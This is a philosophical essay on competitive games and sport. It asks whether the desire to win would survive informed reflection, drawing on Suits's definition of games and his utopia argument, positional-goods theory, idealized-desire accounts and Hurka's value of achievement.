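# Competitive Games and Sport: Would the Wish to Win Survive Informed Reflection?

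## Games, positional desires and the test of reflection

A competitive game is one in which players or teams try to outdo one another under agreed rules, as in chess, tennis, bridge, football and sprinting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) traces athletic contests back to Sumer and Egypt, where people used them to train for war, and to classical Greece, where competitors used them to show excellence. The academic field of philosophy of sport dates from the 1970s, and much of it concerns what players want and whether it is worth having.

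Most keen players, if they thought hard about whether their game deserves the hours they give it, would probably defend it. They might mention the skill, the company or the tension of a close finish. Yet only one side can win, so each player's wish to beat the other can come true only if the other's wish fails. Wishes for good health or fine weather don't conflict in this way. There is therefore something odd about defending the practice as a whole, since it depends on players' wishes to win and reliably frustrates about half of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the wish to win would survive if players fully understood what it is, where it came from and what it does to the people they beat. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a fairly exact idea of what a game is, what kind of desire the wish to win is, and what it means for a desire to survive reflection.

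### What a game is

Most philosophers of sport start from a definition that Bernard Suits set out in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). It also appears in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978), which argues that people in a utopia would spend their lives playing games. In golf, for example, the player aims to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game) because one can describe and achieve it without any game; anybody can walk up to the green and drop a ball in the cup. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of achieving the goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway but must hit it with clubs and play it from where it lies. The player accepts these rules because they make the game possible, and Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude. In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary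 obstacles".

The attitude matters because people often use inefficient means without playing anything. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, give the case of a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. He regrets the obstacle and would remove it if he could. Suits makes the same point with a dialogue about Smith, a traveler whom somebody has mistaken for a runner in a race. Smith wants to get from A to C and would like the rule against going through B repealed. Jones is also on his way to C but opposes repeal. He wants to get there before Robinson and without passing through B, and has no particular interest in being at C.

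The definition faces two objections. Wittgenstein thought that games share only loose family resemblances and that no set of conditions could cover them all. Others object that people can occasionally break a rule and still be playing. In reply to the first, Hurka and Tasioulas argue that a few counterexamples would do little harm as long as the definition picks out something unified and close to what people mean by "game". That seems good enough for the question of winning.

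Suits's definition does not mention an opponent. Jones has Robinson to beat, but a solitary climber who refuses the helicopter is also playing a game in Suits's sense. In sprinting, comparison with others is part of the prelusory goal, since the runner tries to cross a line before the other runners do. In golf, the prelusory goal involves nobody else, and comparison comes in only with the idea of winning. Suits separates three purposes that a long-distance runner might have for entering a race: to take part, to win, and to cross the line ahead of the rest. A runner who crosses first by cutting across the infield has not won, because winning requires using the permitted means. Suits regards taking part as a goal of the runner's life, like wealth or security, and strictly speaking not as part of the game. The definition therefore allows someone to want to play without wanting to beat anyone.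 In 1988, however, Suits defined *sports* as competitive events with a superior participant, so only his definition of games leaves out competition.

### Positional goods and positional desires

Economists use the term "positional good" for some of the things people compete over. Fred Hirsch coined it in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it crisply. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) defends the reading that Hirsch meant a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years and without a loss of quality. His examples include old master paintings, access to the seashore and leadership jobs, and he also had in mind the satisfaction people take in being above others. Even if economic growth puts a refrigerator in every kitchen, it cannot give everyone the top job.

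Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later gave the term a different meaning, which most philosophers now follow. In *More on Positional Goods*, Brighouse (2004) summarized their paper as saying that a good is positional when its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. This definition no longer refers to supply, only to whether your share is worth less to you because others have more.

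A championship title is positional on either account, since there is only one a season and it would be worth little if every club held it. A good backhand falls outside Hirsch's class because any number of people can have one, but its value as a means of winning falls as other people's backhands improve. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, describes a master's degree in the same way, since the jobs it opens depend on how many other applicants have one. A backhand presumably also has some value that doesn't depend on anyone else's, such as the pleasure of striking the ball cleanly, and Brighouse notes that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. Much of the disagreement about winning is over how much of the value of an athlete's skill is positional.

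A desire is positional if its satisfaction depends on how one stands relative to others. This differs from a desire for a positional good. A professional who enters a tournament only to pay off her mortgage with the prize money is competing for something only one entrant can win, but she wants the money and would take it just as gladly from a lottery. A woman who wants to finish above her sister has a positional desire even if nothing else is at stake.

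Redistribution does not help with desires like the second woman's. Tyssedal makes a similar point about jobs. If three attractive posts go to the three best educated of ten candidates, reducing everyone's education still leaves three posts and seven disappointed people. Similarly, a rule that made every player in a league worse would still leave only one champion.

### Three wishes

The phrase "wanting to win" covers at least three desires, and reflection may affect them differently. The wish to win, in the narrow sense, is the desire to beat a particular opponent in a particular contest, and it is either fulfilled or not by the end of the match. The wish to rank higher is the lasting desire to be a better player than others. The wish for esteem is the desire for the standing that victory brings outside the game, from honours and prize ceremonies to the respect of colleagues who have heard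 about it.

Winning, ranking above an opponent, and receiving prizes or admiration can easily occur separately. A grandmaster who loses a single game to an amateur still ranks far above him, but may be furious about the loss. A runner who cuts across the infield unseen can collect the medal and the admiration, but on Suits's account she has not won. Suits also excludes cash prizes and admiring audiences from the lusory attitude. He treats them as things some players may hope for, whereas every player must accept the rules.

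The wishes also differ in how much frustration they cause. Two evenly matched friends who play every week can each win half the time, so over a year both can satisfy the wish to win, but they cannot both be the better player on any given day. Both can be esteemed, because people admire losers as well. Suits remarks that almost any exercise of skill, even goldfish swallowing, will draw some admiration. Esteem may therefore be only partly positional, though a champion would very likely receive less of it if there were many more champions.

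A fierce wish to win does not exclude other attachments either. Hurka and Tasioulas tell a story about the baseball player Pete Rose, whom people disliked for how far he would go to win. Near the end of the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, he told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost the game, and afterwards he said something similar to his own manager. One man's remarks in the excitement of a famous game are thin evidence about what players in general want, but they suggest that a person can care intensely about the result and also value the contest whatever the result.

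### Win-lose and zero-sum

Writers on positional competition commonly call it a zero-sum game, as Hirsch did. Strictly, a contest is zero-sum only when one side's gains exactly equal the other's losses. Drissen argues that hardly any real competition meets this standard if we count, as Brighouse and Swift do, the value of the good to the people who compete for it. Her example is a party leadership that Ana and Ben both seek and only one can have. If the post is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben is lukewarm, her gain from winning is larger than his loss. Counting power or access to resources instead of feelings does not make the two equal either. Ben keeps the job he had, and there is no reason to think that he loses exactly as much as Ana acquires.

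Drissen would rather call positional competition win-lose than zero-sum. One party can gain only if another loses, but the total can be positive or negative. A gain of 5 for the winner may go with a loss of 1 for the loser, or with a loss of 10. A defender of the zero-sum label could reply that the total amount of status is fixed, so whatever status one person gains, someone else must lose. Drissen accepts that the label might fit status in the abstract, but she thinks this tells us little because nobody has status by itself. It comes attached to a post, a house or a car, and the value these things have of their own keeps the gains and losses from cancelling out.

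Whether a competition is labelled zero-sum affects the verdict on it. A utilitarian, who looks only at total welfare, would have to be indifferent to every contest that really was zero-sum. Someone who gives double weight to losses among the worse off would oppose a contest in which a better-off winner gains 5 and a worse-off loser loses 5, but could accept one in which the loser loses only 1. Tyssedal adds that "zero-sum" was never quite right even for the goods Hirsch described. A nearly fixed supply can still grow a little, and Hirsch mainly complained that competition for such goods is wasteful, since "no one sees better" if everyone stands on tiptoe, which makes the competition negative-sum.

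The idea needs one adjustment for games. Drissen's loser ends up with a lower payoff because someone else has gained. The loser of a chess game does worse than if he had won, but he may still do better than if he had stayed at home. It is therefore safer to call a game win-lose only with respect to rank, since one side can rank higher only if another ranks lower, whatever the total benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position of Robert Simon and other "mutualist" philosophers of sport, who call sport non-zero-sum for much the same reason. They argue that opponents push each other to improve, which can benefit the loser too. They use "zero-sum" more loosely than its strict meaning, for a contest that benefits only the winner.

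Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a close match is worth 5 to each player for the play itself, that winning adds 3, and that losing subtracts 3. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets 2. The effects of winning and losing cancel out, but the match as a whole yields 10, and even the loser does better than by not playing, which counts as 0. In a mismatch where the play is worth only 1 to each, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets −2. The total is still positive, but the loser would have done better not to play. The last row of the table reflects Drissen's point that people care to different degrees, by showing a close match in which losing subtracts 10 from the loser instead of 3.

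| Match | Worth of the play to each | Winner | Loser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Mismatch | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Close, with a loser who minds by 10 | 5 | 8 | −5 | 3 |

A loser still gains overall if he values the play more than he minds losing. Before the match, nobody knows who will lose. With even chances, the close match in the first row is worth 5 on average to each player. In the mismatch, a player whose chance of winning is *p* can expect 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2, which is above zero only if *p* is more than one third. An outsider with one chance in ten can expect −1.4, so he has good reason to look for another opponent.

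The idea that close matches are worth more is an assumption, though a natural one. The philosopher Scott Kretchmar holds that people invent games to give themselves a challenge that is "just right", and in a two-sided game the opponent is a large part of the challenge. A tennis example from the economist Theodore Bergstrom, which Collins discusses in *The benefits of competition*, suggests the same. Two players win equally often until A improves. B then plays harder, or pays for lessons, until they are level again. By Hirsch's reasoning, B has spent effort or money and A is no better off. Bergstrom thinks this need not follow, because both may enjoy the harder contest; in the terms used above, the 5 may have become a 6. Collins has some sympathy with the argument but wonders how many such examples come from competition in other parts of life.

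The numbers separate the worth of the play from the worth of the result, but the two may be connected. Perhaps a close match is gripping only because both players badly want to win it. If so, taking away the wish to win would remove the 3s, which would help losers, but it would also shrink each player's 5. It is not obvious by how much.

### Surviving reflection

People revise their desires as they learn more, and they often regard the revision as progress. Loeb (1995) observes that such cases have been central to a popular family of theories, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if fully informed. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives a cartoonish example. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. A chess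 player who treasures his boyhood victories over his father, and then learns that his father let him win, is in a somewhat similar position.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy and irrational if it would fade. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without anyone pressing values on him. For the wish to win, the facts would include how little depends on where a ball ends up, how the opponent feels after losing, and where the wish came from, perhaps a childhood in which only first place earned praise.

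Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an adviser for an ordinary person, A. The adviser, A+, is a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual circumstances. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that this indirect wording is meant to avoid a known problem. Full information may itself change what a person has reason to want, so that the informed person's wants suit him and not the ordinary person. For example, A+ could fully analyse any chess position and would presumably find chess as dull as noughts and crosses, but he may well want A, whose powers of thought are ordinary, to keep playing.

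Murphy (1999), comparing several theories of this family, notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while Railton requires full information, and that only Railton appeals to second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have. That last difference could determine whether the wish to win passes the test. A player might go through Brandt's therapy and lose the wish. Railton's adviser, who cares no more about winning than the cured player does, might still want him to have the wish when he plays, because the game is poorer without it. Conversely, a craving to be top of the table might survive every fact the person is shown, and an adviser might still want the person rid of it.

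Both accounts are contested as definitions of what is good for someone. Rosati (1995), who calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts, points out that they need refinement, since a fully informed person may want herself to want things that are no part of her own good. A father might, on full reflection, want to lose to his small daughter for her sake. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's version can hardly achieve all its goals. One can still ask how reflection would affect a desire without deciding whether either account correctly defines a person's good. Informed reflection here means reconsidering a desire with full knowledge of its object, causes and effects. The desire survives if the person would still have it afterwards or, following Railton, would still want to have it while playing.

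Some proposals for steering powerful AI rest on the same idea. They give an AI system an idealized-values target, which is a goal that designers define by what people would want after informed reflection rather than what they want now. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The attraction is that a system with such a goal would not keep serving mistakes like Alfred's. It would give no weight in itself to a wish to win that reflection would dissolve, however strong the wish was at the time. If the wish survived reflection in both players, the system still could not satisfy both, because only one of them can win the match.

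## The argument that utopian lives would consist of playing games

To find out what people want for its own sake, Suits (1978) imagined in *The Grasshopper* a world where they already have everything they want as a means to something else. He concluded that they would spend their lives playing games. If so, keen players are right to think that their games are worth the time, but it is less clear that he gives them any reason to want to beat each other.

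The book is a dialogue in the style of Plato. Its hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works and then dies in the winter. Suits keeps the plot but reverses the moral, so that the Grasshopper is right about how to live and his death is bad luck. The Grasshopper debates this with two disciples, Skepticus and Prudence, partly through parables that readers still interpret in very different ways. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, read the book alongside the papers that Suits's widow gave to the University of Waterloo, which include a finished sequel and some remarks on cheats, victories and competitive urges.

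### The steps of the argument

Out of dialogue form, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines supply whatever people now work to get.
2. Work is worth doing only for what it gets, so nobody has a reason to work.
3. Politics, morality, art, science and the effortful side of love all depend on something being wrong or missing, so they lose their occasions too.
4. People with nothing to strive for would be unbearably bored.
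5. In a game, people give themselves something to strive for by accepting obstacles they could avoid.
6. So the lives of people in utopia would consist of playing games.

The utopians operate their machines by telepathy, so anyone who wants a house has one. Suits also supposes that a new therapy or drug has cured every psychological disturbance, and that people know everything there is to know. The second step follows from his definitions of work as doing things we value for the sake of something else and play as doing things we value for their own sake. He describes a prudent person as someone who gives up a good thing only when she must do so to get a better one, and who would ideally never have to. In a 1984 paper he wrote, "We work so that we won't have to work," and added that nothing else made any sense to him.

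For the third step, Suits considers what could occupy utopians. They need no government, because there is plenty of everything and so no competing claims to settle. They need no morality, because nobody can come to harm. Suits compares morality to revolution, which has no place in the society that revolutionaries hope to bring about. Science ends when people have found everything out. He thinks that art would disappear as well, presumably because so much of it is about trouble. Love loses something too, because he thinks that working at a marriage means putting up with each other's failings, and utopians have none. That leaves playing games, which Yorke quotes him as calling "the only remaining candidate for Utopian occupation".

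Suits uses the word "games" more broadly than usual. He describes a utopian who could have a house by wishing for one but builds it by carpentry, because carpentry takes more skill. This man would look like any other builder, but he is a game-player in Suits's sense because he has turned down the easiest way of getting a house in order to do the building. Other utopians do scientific research in the same spirit, though they could get the answers just by asking. The conclusion is therefore less startling than it sounds, since many utopians would be doing roughly what people do now, though they would not have to.

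In the book's last pages, the Grasshopper has a vision of utopians who come to feel that if their lives are merely games, they are scarcely worth living (Mitchell quotes the passage at length in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*). They talk themselves into believing that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others, and eventually pass a law against using the machines. In time, everyone forgets that carpentry and science were ever games, and ordinary games become pastimes again. One of Suits's unpublished fragments turns the story into a cycle. Bored inhabitants of a golden age invent restrictions for themselves. Their descendants mistake the restrictions for necessity and work to abolish it, and when they succeed they are bored again.

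Mitchell, a scholar of media and culture, reads this ending less as a forecast than as an invitation to think about how people come to value work and play as they do. It can also be read as evidence against the wish to play games. The people in it know everything there is to know, and knowing that their obstacles are unnecessary makes them miserable. They are content again only once they have forgotten. If informed people would respond this way, the wish to play games fails the test of informed reflection.

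Suits does not quite concede this, since he describes the discontented utopians as deluding themselves. In his account, the people who see the facts correctly go on playing and know that they are playing. But he suspects that most people could not bear to live without believing that they are doing something useful. Even if he is right, games could still be the best thing to do with unlimited leisure. The argument would then describe what people in utopia would have reason to want, which may not be what most of them would want.

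### How well the premises stand up

Suits was unsure what he was claiming for his utopia. The book calls it the ideal of existence, but his 1984 paper calls it logically inevitable and not ideally desirable. It is inevitable, he argued, because the aim of all work is to make that work unnecessary, and people would achieve this given enough time. Yorke finds the contradiction needless, since a state of affairs can be both inevitable and ideally desirable. A test of people's desires depends on what has happened to the people who use the machines, whether or not anybody ever builds them.

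Yorke argues that the psychological cures would have to come before the machines. Otherwise a furious child who wished a parent dead would get the wish at once. So the utopians have had their motives altered, as well as having everything they want. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, by contrast, desires change only because the person keeps the facts vividly in mind. If utopians love games because of the drug, their preference is little evidence of what informed people would want. Suits could reply that the cure only removes obstacles to clear thinking. That depends on which desires count as disturbances, and two sensible doctors could disagree about whether a fierce wish to win is one.

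The premise about work is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding. Many people like their jobs, or parts of them, but Suits can reply that whatever they would do unpaid is already play, and that they could keep doing it in utopia, as the carpenter does. This reply has some force, but it assumes that nothing of value is lost when the work is no longer needed.

The third premise looks weakest. Suits himself partly retracted it within a few pages, when he allowed that morality might survive as sportsmanship. His account of love is thin, because friends do a great deal together besides tolerating each other. People also do things for their own sake that are not games. Suits himself mentions Aristotle contemplating the Unmoved Mover, which he considers too serious to be play, and a baby splashing water around, which he considers play but not a game. People in utopia could still contemplate,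 splash water or listen to old music. Hurka, in his half of the paper with Tasioulas, finds Suits's arguments that game-playing is the supreme good unpersuasive, and thinks that many other states and activities have comparable value.

Unlike a warm bath, games offer sustained effort towards a goal that one may fail to reach. A narrower conclusion therefore seems safe, that utopians who want to strive will have to play games, because nothing else will require them to strive. How many would want to is a question about human psychology, and the fourth premise is only an assumed answer to it. Suits presents the alternative to games as death by boredom, which is surely too stark, since some people are content doing nothing.

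The fifth premise has a subtler difficulty. Playing a game means choosing an obstacle one doesn't need. But if only games keep the utopians from despair, they do need the obstacles, and they have not really chosen them either, since they were born into a world with nothing else to do. This ought to trouble Suits. In *Games People Play*, the psychiatrist Eric Berne described people who keep up their "games" to survive psychologically, and Suits objected strongly that nobody who has to play is really playing. Yorke's solution is that utopians can always renounce the machines and go back to work. That restores the choice, but going back to work is what brings utopia down in the Grasshopper's vision.

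### The good of making a difference

Someone who accepts the narrower conclusion may still feel that the carpenter's house lacks something that an ordinary house has. Hurka explains what that might be by comparing a political campaign that frees a nation from oppression with winning a high-level chess tournament, supposing that the two are equally complex and difficult. The campaign obviously has better effects, but Hurka thinks it is also the better activity in itself, because bringing about something good adds to the worth of the activity.

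Hurka supports this with a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man spends his life working to preserve Venice, and the city survives after his death because of him. Parfit finds it plausible that the man's life went better than it would have if Venice had been destroyed, even though he never learned the outcome. In Suits's utopia, people could go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but they would not feed anyone who would otherwise have gone hungry or cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka concludes that utopia lacks the good of producing goods that would not otherwise exist, because everything else there is so good. He compares this to G. E. Moore's remark that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain.

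Hurka's objection implies that the unhappy utopians were partly right. They were wrong to think a handmade house better than an identical one made by machines, but right to think that their building lacked a kind of value that building has where people need shelter. Hurka does not say that their world is worse overall. He thinks doing something difficult has value whatever comes of it, so his objection ranks games lower but does not deny their value. A world of difficult games with no hunger or disease might well be better on balance than any world in which farmers and doctors are useful.

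It also bears on victory, though Hurka does not draw this conclusion. The winner of a chess tournament has not added a victory to the world in the way that a doctor adds a recovery, because another player would have won in her place. She has produced something good that would not otherwise exist only if it is good that she won rather than someone else. That may matter a great deal to her, but it is harder to see why it should matter to anyone else, apart from her friends.

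### Whether the games could fill the time

Yorke's main complaint is that Suits says very little about what utopian games would be like. Suits says that they will be wonderful, that they will take as much energy to master and enjoy as people now spend on coping with scarcity, and that we should start designing them. Yorke thinks this leaves Suits with a dilemma. If utopian games resemble ours, they would not offer enough to fill endless leisure. If they are quite different, we have no idea what they are and no rational reason to accept that a life spent on them would be ideal.

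The first half of the dilemma has some force. Noughts and crosses becomes dull once players have worked it out, and a game of pure chance like snakes and ladders has nothing to work out. Chess stays interesting much longer, but perhaps not forever for people with endless time and complete knowledge. On the second half, Yorke holds that the cultural gap between us and people who have never needed anything prevents us from understanding them well enough to design their entertainments. He therefore rejects the supposed duty to begin designing them, but keeps the more modest claim that we can use the idea of a utopia of games as a standard for improving the games we have, above all by asking which human capacities they develop.

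A defender of Suits can reply to both sides of the argument. Even if every game eventually goes stale, a life of games might not, because people could move on to new ones and might enjoy inventing them. Utopians may "know everything" only in the sense that they could look it up. In that case, even if a machine had solved chess, the game would keep most of its difficulty for anyone who chose not to look up the solution. Carpentry, farming and research are already familiar to us, so if they are utopian games too, Yorke's gap is narrower than he thinks. Suits's call to design new games suggests that he expected the familiar ones to run out, but the rest of his view could be right even if he was wrong about that.

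The other line of defence draws on a distinction in *The Grasshopper* between closed games and open ones. A closed game such as chess has a goal, and the game is over when a player reaches it. An open game such as children's cops and robbers has no fixed ending, and the players try to fill their parts as fully as they can for as long as they like. People already play open games, so such games are not unknowable. Players can also extend them indefinitely and change them as they go, so it is not obvious that they would ever exhaust them. But the games might not be gripping enough, since one could reasonably doubt that even a refined version of cops and robbers would hold an adult's attention for a few hundred years.

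On this defence, the games that seem best able to fill endless time are open games, which nobody wins. If utopians mostly played these, the wish to win would have little place in utopia, and Suits's argument would support competitive sport less than a sports fan might expect.

In *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, Antunes considers the argument in light of the history of utopian thought. He traces both Suits's account of games and his utopia to formalism, the approach that defines a game by its rules and the player's attitude to them. He finds the account distinctive but thinks its formalism may limit how far it applies to different kinds of society, and he recommends going beyond it. This suggestion has some merit with regard to competition, because a definition that mentions no opponent doesn't settle whether people in a given society will prefer to climb or to compete.

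### From chosen difficulty to rivals

Neither the carpenter nor the mountaineer who refuses the helicopter has an opponent. Suits defends the view that the climb is a game against critics who find this strained. If the argument works, it shows that people who lacked nothing would want to take on difficulties voluntarily. That is not a positional desire, because the carpenter's satisfaction does not depend on how his house compares with the one next door. Someone could consistently accept all six steps and hold that utopians would build, climb and solve puzzles without ever keeping score. One could even argue that utopians would have to avoid competition, because a world without disappointment could not have losers, and cooperative games would preserve the striving without anyone being defeated.

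Suits pictured it differently. On the page where he lets morality back in as sportsmanship, he also mentions the joy of victory and the bitterness of defeat. Yorke, drawing on the unpublished papers, reports that the utopians play partly to escape boredom and partly "to give non-neurotic vent to their competitive urges". The only scarce goods left are those that the rules of games create, such as pieces, positions on a board and a record of wins. In the sequel Suits therefore calls cheating a special kind of theft, because it takes opportunities that other players have earned with their time and effort. He thinks even worse of spoilsports, whom he calls lusory murderers for refusing to take part in what makes life worth living.

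So Suits assumed that utopians would have opponents and would care about the results. But nothing in the six steps implies that they would have competitive urges, and he seems to have taken these from the world he knew. It is also puzzling that such urges would survive in a population with no psychological disturbances. He must have regarded them as part of a healthy mind, which critics of competition deny.

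The remarks on admiration that Yorke collects give even less support. In his 1973 essay on sport, Suits says that sports, unlike games of pure chance, develop new human capacities that are worth admiring. He is describing sports as they are, and the object of admiration is skill, which many people can have and be admired for at the same time.

His stories about rivals are more revealing, and most of them are warnings. Mitchell closely examines the tale of Ivan and Abdul, retired generals in a backwater capital called Rien-à-faire, or "nothing to do", who are in effect already utopians. They take up sport, lose patience with its arbitrary restrictions and begin to cheat. One of their chess games involves quick-drying glue and ends in an all-night brawl. They come to believe that a past victory is worthless unless it can be turned into lasting domination, and that the only game left for them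 is a fight to the death. The Grasshopper points out that they accept a rule even then, since they agree not to start before the appointed hour. In a talk he gave five years after the book came out, Suits described a football team that kills every side it faces. It can then score whenever it likes, but only because it is no longer playing football.

A gentler example is the businessman J. B. Lovegold, from a 1970 article. Lovegold realizes that for more than a year he has kept a weaker competitor, N. Croach, in business simply because he enjoys competing with him, although it reduces his profits. He has been playing a game without knowing it. Unlike the generals and the footballers, who want victory so much that they destroy the contest, Lovegold gives up some of his victory to keep the contest going. Suits plainly prefers Lovegold. But Lovegold values Croach as an obstacle, much as a climber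 values a steep face, and the story would still make sense if he didn't care much which of them was ahead.

The argument needs at least one more premise to get from chosen difficulty to rivalry. The most natural is that other people make the best obstacles, because an opponent studies, adapts and improves, while a mountain stays the same height however good the climber becomes. If so, utopians would have reason to seek out opponents and try to beat them, since a player who isn't trying makes a poor obstacle. The premise would support the wish to win but not the wish to rank higher, and it counts against wanting to be far better than one's rivals. It is also weaker in utopia than elsewhere, because machines that can grant any wish could presumably provide a tireless opponent exactly as strong as the player. Human rivals would then be necessary only if it mattered that the opponent was a person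 with something at stake.

A different premise would be that utopians still want things that machines cannot supply to everyone, such as first place. This would produce rivalry, but it would also undermine Suits's first step. If utopians crave standing, they have a need that the machines have not met, and contests that help them meet it are partly work by his own definition. If utopians have been cured of the craving, the first step is safe, but this source of rivalry is gone. The example of people who already have far more than they need does not help him much, since some of them seem to compete very hard for status.

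Suits might prefer to say that utopians want wins for their own sake, not for the standing they bring. Wins fit his argument well because a player can win only by permitted means. A utopian who wished the ball over the line would not have won, just as the carpenter who wished for a house would not have built one. But wins may not be scarce. Yorke observes that if utopians live forever, even someone who wins only a quarter of his games will have an unlimited supply of wins.

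The point applies to the wish to win but not to the wish to rank higher. Suppose that two utopians play only each other and that one of them wins three games in four. After 1,000 games, the stronger player has 750 wins and the weaker has 250. With endless time, both would have plenty of wins, but they could not both be the better player. The gap between them would grow by one win for every two games, and the weaker player would never close it unless he improved relative to his friend.

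Success itself may also have value, and in a contest success means winning. Hurka accepts something like this, holding that a person who reaches his goal has done something better than a person who went through the same process but failed through bad luck. If so, a chess player has the same kind of reason to want checkmate as a carpenter has to want his house to stand. Utopians would then have a reason to care about results apart from prizes or applause. However, this gives them no more reason to compete than to do carpentry, and a utopian who disliked seeing other people lose could achieve the same kind of success by building things.

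The last candidate would make comparison matter in carpentry as well. Perhaps people cannot tell whether they have done something difficult, or done it well, without knowing how others have fared at the same task. The carpenter can see for himself that his roof keeps out the rain, but whether it is a fine roof, or a hard one to build, may depend on what other carpenters can manage. If so, anyone who wanted to achieve something difficult in utopia would have to care how he compared with others, though perhaps only as a way of measuring his own achievement.

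## The view that players value excellence and victory only measures it

If comparison matters only as a way of measuring one's own achievement, then players want to do something difficult and do it well, and beating somebody is evidence that they have. Many philosophers of sport hold some version of this view. It is attractive partly because any number of people can play well at the same time, so a desire for excellence does not set players against each other as the wish to win does. Thomas Hurka has given a detailed account of why difficulty should be worth wanting, and Robert Simon a well-known account of how opponents can pursue excellence together. Victory matters slightly more in Hurka's account than in Simon's.

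### Why difficulty might be good

Hurka starts from people's admiration for good players. Britain knights cricketers, and Canada gives hockey players its highest honour. He thinks this admiration rests on a judgement that excellence in games is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives. He offers two arguments that difficult activities are good as such.

The first appeals to what people count as an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't one for most of us, and building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. Difficulty seems to explain most of the difference. The second uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give people the pleasure of any activity they like. Hurka thinks life on the machine is less than ideal largely because people on it have false beliefs about their surroundings and never realize any goals.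 They lack what he calls rational connection to reality, which includes both knowledge, where a person's mind matches the world, and achievement, where she makes the world match her mind, provided the match isn't a matter of luck in either case.

Aristotle thought that an activity aimed at an outside goal gets its value from that goal. Hurka denies this, and he uses games to argue against it because their goals are trivial. If getting a ball into a hole has no value, any value in golf must come from the process. He limits the claim to good games, which are hard but not hopeless, so rock, paper, scissors doesn't qualify. He also admits that his account fits chess better than boxing. Requiring more brute strength makes a lift harder but not more complex, and he leaves open why people value physical difficulty in weightlifting but not in pie-eating contests.

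A second good depends on the player's attitude. A golfer who plays purely for money still plays golf by Suits's definition, because he accepts the rules in order to play. Someone who plays for love of the game accepts them partly because they make golf harder. Hurka holds that if something is good, then loving it for what makes it good is a further good, just as benevolence is good in addition to the happiness it aims at. On this view, the amateur does something good and also loves it for what makes it good.

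A love of difficulty should survive informed reflection fairly well. A golfer who cared about the difficulty of getting the ball into the hole would not be disturbed to learn that nothing depends on its ending up there. Hurka (2019) makes the point modestly in a magazine article, calling success at something difficult "one thing we can rightly care about" and listing pleasure, understanding and love as other human goods.

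### The arithmetic of a match

To show how structure could give an activity value, Hurka imagines seven goals in a hierarchy. To reach a summit, a climber must set up a high camp and fix a rope on the last wall, and each of these requires two smaller tasks. Each goal she achieves other than by luck counts for one unit, plus one more for each goal she achieved as a means to it. The four smallest tasks are worth 1 each, the camp and the rope are worth 3 each, and the summit is worth 7 because she achieved the other six goals as means to it. The total is 7 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 17, whereas seven unrelated achievements would be worth only 7.

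Hurka offers the units as an illustration, and adds that one might give extra weight to variety and precision. Golf does well on both, since a golfer must drive, putt, escape from bunkers and land the ball on a chosen part of the green. One might also give little weight to a hierarchy that just repeats the same task.

If the climber does everything else but bad luck keeps her from the summit, the top goal doesn't count, because only achievements do, and she is left with 10. Hurka applies this to Pete Rose, the fiercely competitive baseball player. If Rose's opponents played as well as he did but his team won the World Series, Rose's play was better in itself, though this may seem harsh on the opponents, who ran and threw just as well. Anyone who thinks the experience machine leaves something out already accepts that it matters whether people reach their goals, as well as what they do and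 feel on the way.

For Hurka, then, victory completes the achievement as well as measuring excellence. But it is valuable because the winner has reached a goal, and the other side's defeat adds nothing to that value.

Hurka does not add together the value that the two players in a match achieve, but his arithmetic can be extended to do so. Suppose that each player has a seven-goal hierarchy with winning at the top, and that the loser achieves everything except the win. The winner has 17 units and the loser has 10, so the match yields 27 whoever wins. An onlooker who cared only about the total would have no reason to favour either player, though each would gain 7 units by winning rather than losing. Two climbers on separate mountains, with hierarchies of the same shape, would have 34 units between them if both reached the top. The match yields 7 fewer because only one player can win.

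This comparison is a little unfair to the match, because a mountain that everyone manages to climb is probably not very hard. If each climber had an even chance of failing at the last step, they would average 13.5 each, or 27 together, the same as the match. Still, in this model rivalry adds value only by making the task harder or richer.

Opponents often do, because they respond to what a player tries, which gives her more to deal with. The table shows how the totals change if they add further goals. In each row, the loser achieves everything except the win.

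| Goals beneath the win | Winner | Loser | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with two smaller goals | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Two, each with three smaller goals | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| As in the first row, with two more goals beneath each of the smallest | 49 | 34 | 83 |

In the second row, one extra task on each side of the hierarchy is enough to raise the match's total above the two successful climbers' 34 units. In the third, the loser has as much as both climbers together. The extra goals there give the loser 24 units more than in the first row, which exceeds the 15 lost through defeat. In the second row, they add only 4 units, and 9 are lost through defeat. The losers' totals would be lower in practice, since opponents also block the goals along the way. A player in the first row who managed only the four smallest tasks would have 4 units, and the match's total would be 21.

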